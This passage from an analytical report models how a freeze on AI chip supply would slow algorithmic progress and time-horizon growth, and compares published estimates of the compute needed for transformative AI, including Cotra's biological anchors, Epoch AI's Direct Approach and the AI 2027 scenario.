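Whitfill and colleagues applied their result to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending. In that forecast, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows. They assumed that growth after 2030 would stay at the rate planned for 2029–2030.

In this projection, models reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent success, the same milestone comes seven years later than on the old trend. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows. With the downward-bending curve, even a one-week horizon at 50 percent success is delayed by seven years instead of two.

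A cutoff would be much more severe than OpenAI's plan, under which compute still grows every year. The starting trend has also sped up since the paper appeared. METR's time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). So the earlier paper's dates may be too late, and the acceleration weakens its premise that the time horizon grows at a constant rate. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, training compute did not accelerate in the same way, so better algorithms or training methods may have contributed more than the paper's model allows.

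### Algorithmic progress on a frozen stock

Under the proportional rule, capability stops growing in the long run if compute does, but algorithms would keep improving for years before progress came close to stopping. Epoch AI points out that companies can still research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute, so a slowdown need not mean a "wall".

The second equation gives the path. With experiment compute E frozen, everything on the right except A is constant, and the solution is

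A(t) / A₀ = (1 + b × g × t)^(1/b),

where g is the growth rate of A at the cutoff and t is the number of years since then. Suppose that algorithms were improving threefold a year, so g = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and that b is 1. After three years,

A(3) / A₀ = 1 + 3 × 1.10 ≈ 4.3.

If the old trend had continued, algorithms would have improved 27-fold. The first doubling takes 11 months, the second another 22 months, and the third almost four years.

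| Value of b | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (old trend) | 3.0 | 27 | 243 | 59,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 7.0 | 14 | 42 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

A value near 1 fits the available evidence. Chan and colleagues average estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research and get 1.01, although those estimates treat researchers, not compute, as the input.

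The starting rate is also uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval from 1.9- to 37-fold. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates from three- to tenfold. This uncertainty matters less than it seems to, because with b at 1 even a tenfold starting rate gives only a 7.9-fold improvement after three years, compared with a thousandfold if that rate had continued.

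A developer could also move chips from experiments to training. If final training runs use a tenth of its research compute, halving the compute for experiments would make those runs 5.5 times as large. If progress is proportional to experiment compute (λ = 1), algorithms would then improve 2.6-fold in three years instead of 4.3-fold, but the developer would still have 3.4 times as much effective compute as with the original split. This gives it a strong reason to use much of the headroom soon after a cutoff, though it would have fewer new ideas in every later year.

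### Algorithms that need larger runs

The formula may be too optimistic, because some algorithms are valuable only in large runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others that puts progress in pretraining at about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If a developer whose runs had stopped growing could achieve only the 1.5-fold rate, its algorithms would improve 2.2-fold in three years with b equal to 1.

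Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² however good the algorithms become, because no run is large enough to make use of them.

They also give a reason why the past may be a poor guide. Researchers expected larger runs every year, so they looked for methods that work well in large runs. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of the runs those chips allow, as university laboratories with few chips already do. Developers would probably need time to change direction, so slow progress in the first year or two would not show which explanation is right.

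### Whether AI researchers could sustain progress

The strongest reason to doubt a slowdown is that AI systems could do the research. The number of chips would be fixed, but better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and these researchers would improve the software further.

Adding this to the second equation changes only one number. Let α be the weight of research labour relative to experiments, and suppose that AI does all of the labour and that its amount grows in proportion to A. The solution has the same form as before, with b replaced by

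c = b − α × λ.

On fixed chips, algorithmic progress slows if c is positive, continues at a constant rate if c is zero, and accelerates if c is negative. The table starts from threefold yearly progress in every case.

| What drives research | c | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments only | 1.00 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Labour and experiments, OpenAI estimate of λ/b | 0.36 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 8.7 |
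| Labour and experiments, higher λ | 0.07 | 2.9 | 7.7 | 19 |
| AI labour only | −0.39 | 4.2 | 150 | – |

The two middle rows set α at 0.67, an estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues use. The last two rows use the average λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues calculate. In the last row, the formula reaches infinity after 2.3 years, so it must become inaccurate before then, but it describes a very fast acceleration.

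The outcome depends heavily on α, and there is little evidence about its value. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's weight were also a third, even the higher λ would give only a 6.6-fold improvement in three years.

Evidence for continued progress comes from Chan and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. They focus on the case where labour is the only input. In the estimates they use, λ/b lies between 1.2 and 1.9 for the three research areas, and any value above 1 means that progress accelerates once AI does all the work. They calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76 percent as long as the last, so the pace would be ten times today's after about a year and a half.

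Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that an AI system needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. The chips could therefore do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's. Even if nine-tenths of the chips were serving customers, the rest could do the work of two million.

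AI is also doing more of the work of developing AI. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. These figures are self-reported, and the remaining work may be harder to automate.

**Evidence for a slowdown.** The 90 percent intervals for the estimates of λ/b are wide, and two of the three extend well below 1. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing quickly. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some gains credited to research may have come from larger runs. If so, λ/b would be lower when the stock of compute is fixed, as it would be after a cutoff.

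Current AI also seems to raise research productivity too little for progress to sustain itself without more compute or people. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, that would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from AI after the company's models had improved by 16 points, which is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also expect the gain per point to keep rising, so it could pass 15 percent in the near future.

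METR found rapidly diminishing returns when it directly tested AI agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human effort kept producing gains. The test covered only one optimisation problem, and newer agents may keep finding improvements for longer.

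More researchers would help little if each idea had to wait for chips to test it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour can replace research compute, known as the elasticity of substitution, σ. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Extra labour can make up for missing compute if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, fixed compute eventually caps the total research effort, however many AI researchers there are.

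They estimated σ in two ways. When they used total research compute, they got 2.58, which means that labour replaces compute easily. When they used the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, they got −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

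The two estimates differ because the price of computing fell relative to wages while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that in 2024 OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over the years, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

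A cutoff would remove part of the problem, because experiments would stop needing more compute once the largest runs stopped growing. Until then, a developer that used its remaining headroom for larger runs would make the problem worse. If its largest run grew 12-fold, experiments at the same relative size would also need 12 times the compute. AI researchers could avoid this increase if they learned to predict the results of large runs from small ones, which developers can already do to some extent.

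Other recent work leaves the dispute open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the replacement of human researchers but explicitly leaves out limits on training and experiment compute, so it cannot settle what would happen after a cutoff. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says it is unclear whether AI research is already slowing as ideas become harder to find, or whether automation will first raise productivity dramatically.

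### How soon progress would slow

The final table combines the ceilings with these paths for algorithms. It assumes that the largest run at the cutoff is on trend, that developers use the headroom at the old pace of fivefold growth a year, and that γ stays at 0.45. With compute growing fivefold and algorithms threefold, the time horizon would lengthen about 3.4-fold a year, or double every seven months. "Visibly slows" here means that the horizon takes more than twice that long to double.

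| Scenario | Years until growth visibly slows | Growth in the following year | Yearly growth five years after the cutoff | Total growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cutoff | – | 3.4-fold | 3.4-fold | 470-fold |
| Low ceiling, experiments only | 0.4 | 1.3-fold | 1.08-fold | 3-fold |
| Middle ceiling, experiments only | 1.5 | 1.2-fold | 1.08-fold | 7-fold |
| High ceiling, experiments only | 2.3 | 1.1-fold | 1.08-fold | 12-fold |
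| Middle ceiling, labour and experiments (c = 0.36) | 1.5 | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold | 12-fold |
| Middle ceiling, new algorithms need larger runs | 1.5 | None | None | 5-fold |
| Middle ceiling, AI labour only | No slowdown | Faster than before | – | – |

A higher ceiling delays the slowdown but makes it sharper, because algorithmic progress will have weakened by then. In the first year of the middle case, the time horizon would still lengthen 2.9-fold, which observers could easily mistake for normal variation. After a year and a half, training compute would reach its limit and growth would fall abruptly. If a developer needed longer to gather the chips, its slowdown would start earlier and be gentler.

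The middle case with both labour and experiments seems the most plausible for a cutoff in 2026. AI already does a substantial part of the research, but the best available estimates, which come from a period of growing compute, put its contribution below the level needed for self-sustaining progress. The assumption that AI does all the labour is too generous for 2026, although human researchers would do some of the work that AI could not.

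Training compute would probably reach its limit sooner after a cutoff in 2028 or 2029 than after an earlier one, because the leading developers would already be using more of the world's chips. But AI systems would be better researchers by then, so algorithmic progress would be more likely to continue after training compute stopped growing.

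## Whether a frozen ceiling would fall short of transformative AI

*Forecasting transformative AI*, a guide to the best-known forecast based on compute, describes transformative AI as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". It focuses on systems that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Other forecasters ask when AI could meet a more demanding standard, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), by doing every cognitive task as well as a human professional.

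A cutoff would keep AI below either level if training a system at that level took more compute than the ceiling, which is about 4 × 10^28 FLOP in the middle case for late 2026. Published estimates of the compute needed span more than ten orders of magnitude, and most predate the current generation of models.

### Converting between algorithm years

The compute requirement for transformative AI has to be stated in effective compute, with a reference year for the algorithms. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives the example that one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

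Suppose that a transformative model would take 10^34 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since then, each operation in 2026 does the work of 3^6 = 729 operations in 2020, and the requirement has fallen to

10^34 / 729 ≈ 1.4 × 10^31 FLOP.

The answer depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's interval runs from twofold to sixfold a year. Over six years, the low end gives 1.6 × 10^32 FLOP and the high end gives 2 × 10^29. The conversion also assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute in runs of every size, although some gains may appear only in large runs.

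### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the requirement by comparing AI training with several biological processes. Ajeya Cotra wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. She gave most weight to a group of hypotheses in which a transformative model resembles a very large neural network of the 2020 kind. For these,

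training compute = F × H × D.

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience. Cotra's central value is 10^16, ten times her estimate for the human brain. D is the number of data points, which she extrapolated from how data needs grow with model size. H is the *effective horizon length*, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. It could be a second for predicting the next word and months for learning a difficult skill.

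A reader's comment on Cotra's later *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives the report's median for D as 22 trillion. The table uses that number to show how much depends on H. The last column divides the 2026 requirement by the middle ceiling.

| Effective horizon | FLOP, 2020 algorithms | FLOP, 2026 algorithms | Multiple of the middle ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 1.3 × 10^31 | 1.8 × 10^28 | 0.4 |
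| One day | 1.9 × 10^34 | 2.6 × 10^31 | 600 |
| One year | 6.9 × 10^36 | 9.5 × 10^33 | 220,000 |

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She put 20 percent weight on short horizons, 30 percent on medium ones of hours or days, and 15 percent on long ones.

Cotra gave three other anchors less weight. The "lifetime" hypothesis (5 percent) takes the roughly 10^24 operations a human brain performs by the age of 32 and multiplies them by a thousand, because machines have needed far more experience than people. The "genome" hypothesis (10 percent) assumes that the number of parameters is close to the amount of information in human DNA. The "evolution" hypothesis (10 percent) adds up the operations of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, at 10^25 a second for 10^16 seconds, or 10^41 FLOP. Cotra left the last 10 percent for requirements above all of these.

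She also ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP, the size of the largest run of 2019, and discounted those up to 10^27. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have paid for it already.

### What has happened to the anchors since 2020

Cotra's median forecast of around 2050 for transformative AI is now mainly of historical interest. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She relied largely on one study of image classifiers and assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, but the actual rate was closer to 200 percent. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. She had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had researched least.

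That mistake affects the forecast date of transformative AI but not the compute requirement in 2020 algorithms, which is harder to check. If the largest training run of late 2026 is on trend at 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP, it is equivalent to 2.7 × 10^30 FLOP in 2020 algorithms. That is far above the lifetime hypothesis's central value of 10^27, which counts against the hypothesis, although Cotra allowed for a long tail of higher values. It is about a fifth of the requirement for a one-minute horizon, so current models are not yet a full test of the short-horizon hypothesis.

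The essay rules out a horizon of seconds because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and has moved on to tasks that take hours. But METR's time horizon describes the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's effective horizon describes the feedback a model needs in training. If models trained largely on predicting the next word can do programming tasks that take people hours, long tasks may not need long training horizons, which would favour Cotra's hypotheses that require less training compute. Reinforcement learning on longer tasks weakens that inference, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of it the newest models needed.

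Chinchilla, a scaling study DeepMind published in 2022, found that data needs grow in direct proportion to model size, whereas Cotra's 2020 report had assumed that they grow with the 0.8 power of model size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with the report's 3 × 10^14 parameters would need 6 × 10^15 tokens, about 270 times the earlier estimate. Some readers of Cotra's update instead concluded that a model much smaller than the brain might perform as well if it had enough data. The finding therefore raises the requirement if the model must be as large as the brain, but lowers it if the model only has to match the brain's performance.

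By 2022 Cotra had moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040, partly because she had lowered the level of capability she thought it required. She now thought it would be enough for AI systems to automate most machine learning research and engineering, since they could then develop the remaining capabilities.

### Davidson's model and the Direct Approach

Davidson used Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement but added the effects of rising investment and of AI that speeds up its own development. His median date was 2043, compared with the 2053 he gives for Cotra's framework. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2025 review by John Crox reran the model with newer growth rates from Epoch AI and got 2030. Nearly all of the shift came from faster growth in effective compute, so the rerun gives no new evidence of how much compute is needed.

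Epoch AI's Direct Approach starts from the performance of language models instead of from biology. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, ask how much compute it would take to imitate a person so well that a trained expert could not tell the difference over a long piece of work. Suppose that a model's average prediction error is ε above the lowest possible error. Each token then gives an ideal judge about ε units of evidence that a machine wrote it, so the text that can pass as human has a length proportional to 1/ε. In the Chinchilla results, ε falls with roughly the 0.15 power of compute. Making convincing text ten times as long therefore takes

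10^(1/0.15) ≈ 5 million times

as much compute. The result is very sensitive to the exponent and to how long a text has to pass.

Barnett and Besiroglu present the method as an upper bound, because a system could automate a job without writing exactly as a human would. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023), Barnett set a hard upper limit of about 10^40 FLOP and a central estimate between 10^30 and 10^35, assuming 2022 algorithms. Epoch AI also published an interactive version, the *Direct Approach interactive model*, with a warning that its outputs do not represent the researchers' overall views.

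In the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), Barnett centred his distribution for the requirement at 10^32 FLOP in 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. One reader thought the article's model put the requirement too high, because developers would find better training methods than imitation, and suggested about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, or 10^29 FLOP. In 2026 algorithms that would be 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP, the size the trend gives for today's largest run. No transformative system has appeared so far, which is some evidence against a requirement that low, though the reader's reasoning could be sound even if the most likely value is wrong by a factor of ten.

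### The compute in AI 2027

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) worked out the training runs for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. In the scenario, the leading company finishes a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP in February 2026 and one of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in March 2027. It then trains the second model further, adding 10^28 FLOP by August and another 10^28 by December. Superhuman AI researchers arrive in the third quarter of 2027 and superintelligence in the fourth.

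The total, 4 × 10^28 FLOP, is almost equal to the middle ceiling. A cutoff in late 2026 would therefore still allow every training run in the scenario, but it would make the research between them much harder. Dean expects the leading company to use an average of 15 million H100e in the last quarter of 2027 and to spend 35 percent of its compute on experiments. To match that use with the world's stock frozen at 39 million H100e, one company would have to control nearly two-fifths of it. The scenario's final systems also depend on algorithms that improve far faster than today's, so this total is not an estimate of what transformative AI would need with current methods.

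Dean's forecast of the world's chip stock has been fairly accurate. He expected 18 million H100e by the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's figure of 20 million, and 40 million a year later, compared with an extrapolated 49 million. If the largest training run followed the fivefold trend, it would have reached 4 × 10^27 FLOP about eight months late. Overall progress has also been slower than in the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* calculates that the observed pace would move full automation of coding to mid-2028 and superintelligence to mid-2030. Two of the scenario's writers had median forecasts of 2029 and the early 2030s for full coding automation.

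### How likely a cutoff is to make the difference

A cutoff changes the outcome by a given date only if the requirement lies between two amounts: the effective compute available with the cutoff (L) and the effective compute that uninterrupted growth would have provided (U). If the requirement is below L, developers can reach it anyway. If it is above U, they would not have reached it by that date even with new chips. For a requirement whose base-10 logarithm is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability is

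Φ((log U − μ) / σ) − Φ((log L − μ) / σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

For example, three years of threefold annual algorithmic progress lower the centre of Barnett's distribution from 10^32 to 3.7 × 10^30 FLOP. With 2026 algorithms, μ is therefore 30.6, and σ is 3. The largest current run, at 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP, is one standard deviation below the centre, so 16 percent of the distribution lies below it. The absence of transformative AI rules out that 16 percent, at least if developers are using their compute well.

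Without a cutoff, three more years of growth would multiply training compute by 125 and the efficiency of algorithms by 27, so U is 1.2 × 10^31 FLOP. A run of that size would use about 15 percent of the world's chips for 100 days, if chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year. With a cutoff, the middle ceiling and an 8.7-fold improvement in algorithms, the case in which AI does part of the research, give an L of 3.7 × 10^29. The probability is then

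Φ((31.1 − 30.6) / 3) − Φ((29.6 − 30.6) / 3) ≈ 0.57 − 0.37 = 0.20,

and dividing by the remaining 84 percent raises it to 24 percent.

The table repeats the calculation for other dates. The percentages are the chance that effective compute has reached the requirement.

| Date | No cutoff | Cutoff in October 2026 | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | 13% | 12% | 1 |
| October 2029 | 49% | 25% | 24 |
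| October 2031 | 75% | 31% | 44 |

For 2031, the largest run without a cutoff is limited to 20 percent of the world's chips, because five more years of fivefold annual growth would require nearly 60 percent. A cutoff makes almost no difference in the first year, when developers can still use up their headroom. Its effect grows later because the scenario without a cutoff keeps improving.

With a cutoff, the chance by 2029 would be 14 percent under the low ceiling and 33 percent under the high one. The spread of the distribution matters more. If the standard deviation were one order of magnitude instead of three, with the same centre, the chance by 2029 would be 70 percent without a cutoff and 16 percent with one. Barnett's wide distribution puts much of its weight on requirements that are either already within reach or too high to reach in three years of growth, and a cutoff makes no difference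 in either case.

The example also leaves out delays in building and deploying such systems, which Barnett considered important. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* included those delays and estimated a 47 percent chance of transformative AI before 2043.

Recent forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive also imply something about how much compute it requires. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes current opinion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s. If both trends continued, effective compute at the start of 2030 would be nearly 7,000 times today's, whereas three years after a cutoff it would be about 100 times today's. So even someone who expects transformative AI as early as 2030 should expect a cutoff to delay it considerably, if their forecast depends on continued growth in compute. A forecaster who expects most of the progress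 to come from AI researchers has less reason to expect such a delay.

### The case that present compute is enough

Human learning suggests that much smaller training runs could suffice for transformative AI. A commenter on Cotra's update calculates that a 30-year-old's brain has performed about 10^23 operations, less than the 3 × 10^23 used to train GPT-3. Cotra's own figure is higher, at 10^24, but today's largest training run, if on trend, has used thousands of times as much. On this view, developers already have enough chips but lack a better learning algorithm, so the ceiling would not prevent transformative AI.

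Cotra gave two reasons to doubt that the brain is a fair comparison. Evolution may have given babies ways of learning about faces, objects and language that a machine has to acquire from data. Models have also needed much more experience than people. GPT-3, for example, trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading. Some readers of her update replied that the genome holds far too little information to specify much of what an adult brain knows. It could still specify a very good learning method, and nobody knows how to write one down.

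The brain shows that the compute requirement could be low with the right algorithm, but it is little evidence of when anyone would find that algorithm. A cutoff would slow the search to the extent that researchers need large-scale experiments.

Developers' recent choices provide weaker evidence. GPT-5 probably did not use a much better pretrained model, and from this Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) infers that OpenAI saw little to gain from more pretraining compared with more reinforcement learning. Better use of compute can evidently substitute for a larger run for a while. But reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute, and the article predicts that progress will become harder to extrapolate after about four years, partly because compute growth will probably slow.

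### The case that no amount would be enough

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence however large they become. If he is right, no amount of compute would make current methods sufficient, and a cutoff could delay transformative AI only by slowing the search for different ones. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a shorter account of Davidson's framework, notes that the framework's distribution over compute requirements can include some probability that "no amount would be enough". Giving that possibility a 20 percent probability in the example above would reduce the difference in 2029 from 24 to 19 percentage points.

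Cotra wrote that training could fall short of transformative AI if the method kept settling on mediocre solutions, even in a network large enough to hold a transformative one. She doubted this would happen, because simple training methods had already produced a wide range of useful behaviour.

Progress since then supports her view more than it supports a hard limit. Models have kept improving with scale, and their time horizon on METR's tasks has gone from minutes to many hours. This makes it harder to argue that language models cannot do extended work at all. But most of those tasks involve software and have results that a program can check. Longer horizons on them do not show that the same methods will produce good scientific judgement or handle work whose success takes months to recognise, so it is still unclear how much of the economy or of science the models could eventually take over.

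### Whether there is a threshold at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, rejected the method of biological anchors. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts that he thought the amounts of computation in brains and evolution were poor evidence of how much a machine that works differently would need. He also expected new ideas to change how much computation was needed in ways that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not capture, much as engineers could not build an aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920. If so, an estimate such as 10^34 FLOP applies only to one year's methods, and it is a mistake to convert it to another year's.

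According to the essay, no such break has occurred. Scaling trends have mostly held, and the reasoning models of 2024 changed the pace of progress without making earlier measurements useless. But six years of smooth progress cannot rule out a later break. The essay concedes that Yudkowsky was right to expect transformative AI sooner than Cotra did, because he allowed for either fast progress with existing methods or new methods being discovered.

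A commenter on Barnett's article drew a different lesson from flight, noting that the Wright brothers needed powerful engines but beat rivals who had focused on engine power and neglected the theory of flight. Compute and ideas may likewise both be necessary. If so, no amount of one can replace the other, and multiplying them into a single quantity overstates what either can do alone.

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, objected that Cotra's model mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since enough cheap computing will eventually meet almost any requirement. The essay treats this as a minor problem because AI seems likely to arrive before Moore's law ends. The assumption fails under a leading-edge cutoff, so the amount of computing required matters much more than it did in Cotra's forecast.

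Davidson's framework uses a range instead of a single threshold. His best guess is that training AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value, though he considered anything from ten to 100 million times plausible. If AI could do a fifth of the tasks at the time of a cutoff, the roughly 100-fold growth in effective compute over the next three years would cover half of the 10,000-fold gap on a logarithmic scale. Developers could also make up for some missing training by letting models compute for longer on each task, if they had enough chips to run them.

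The point on this range at which a system becomes transformative depends on the definition. Cotra's revised definition would include AI that automates most machine-learning research, which could arrive well before AI that can do every job. A cutoff could therefore leave enough compute for transformative AI under that definition but too little for AGI as Davidson defines it.
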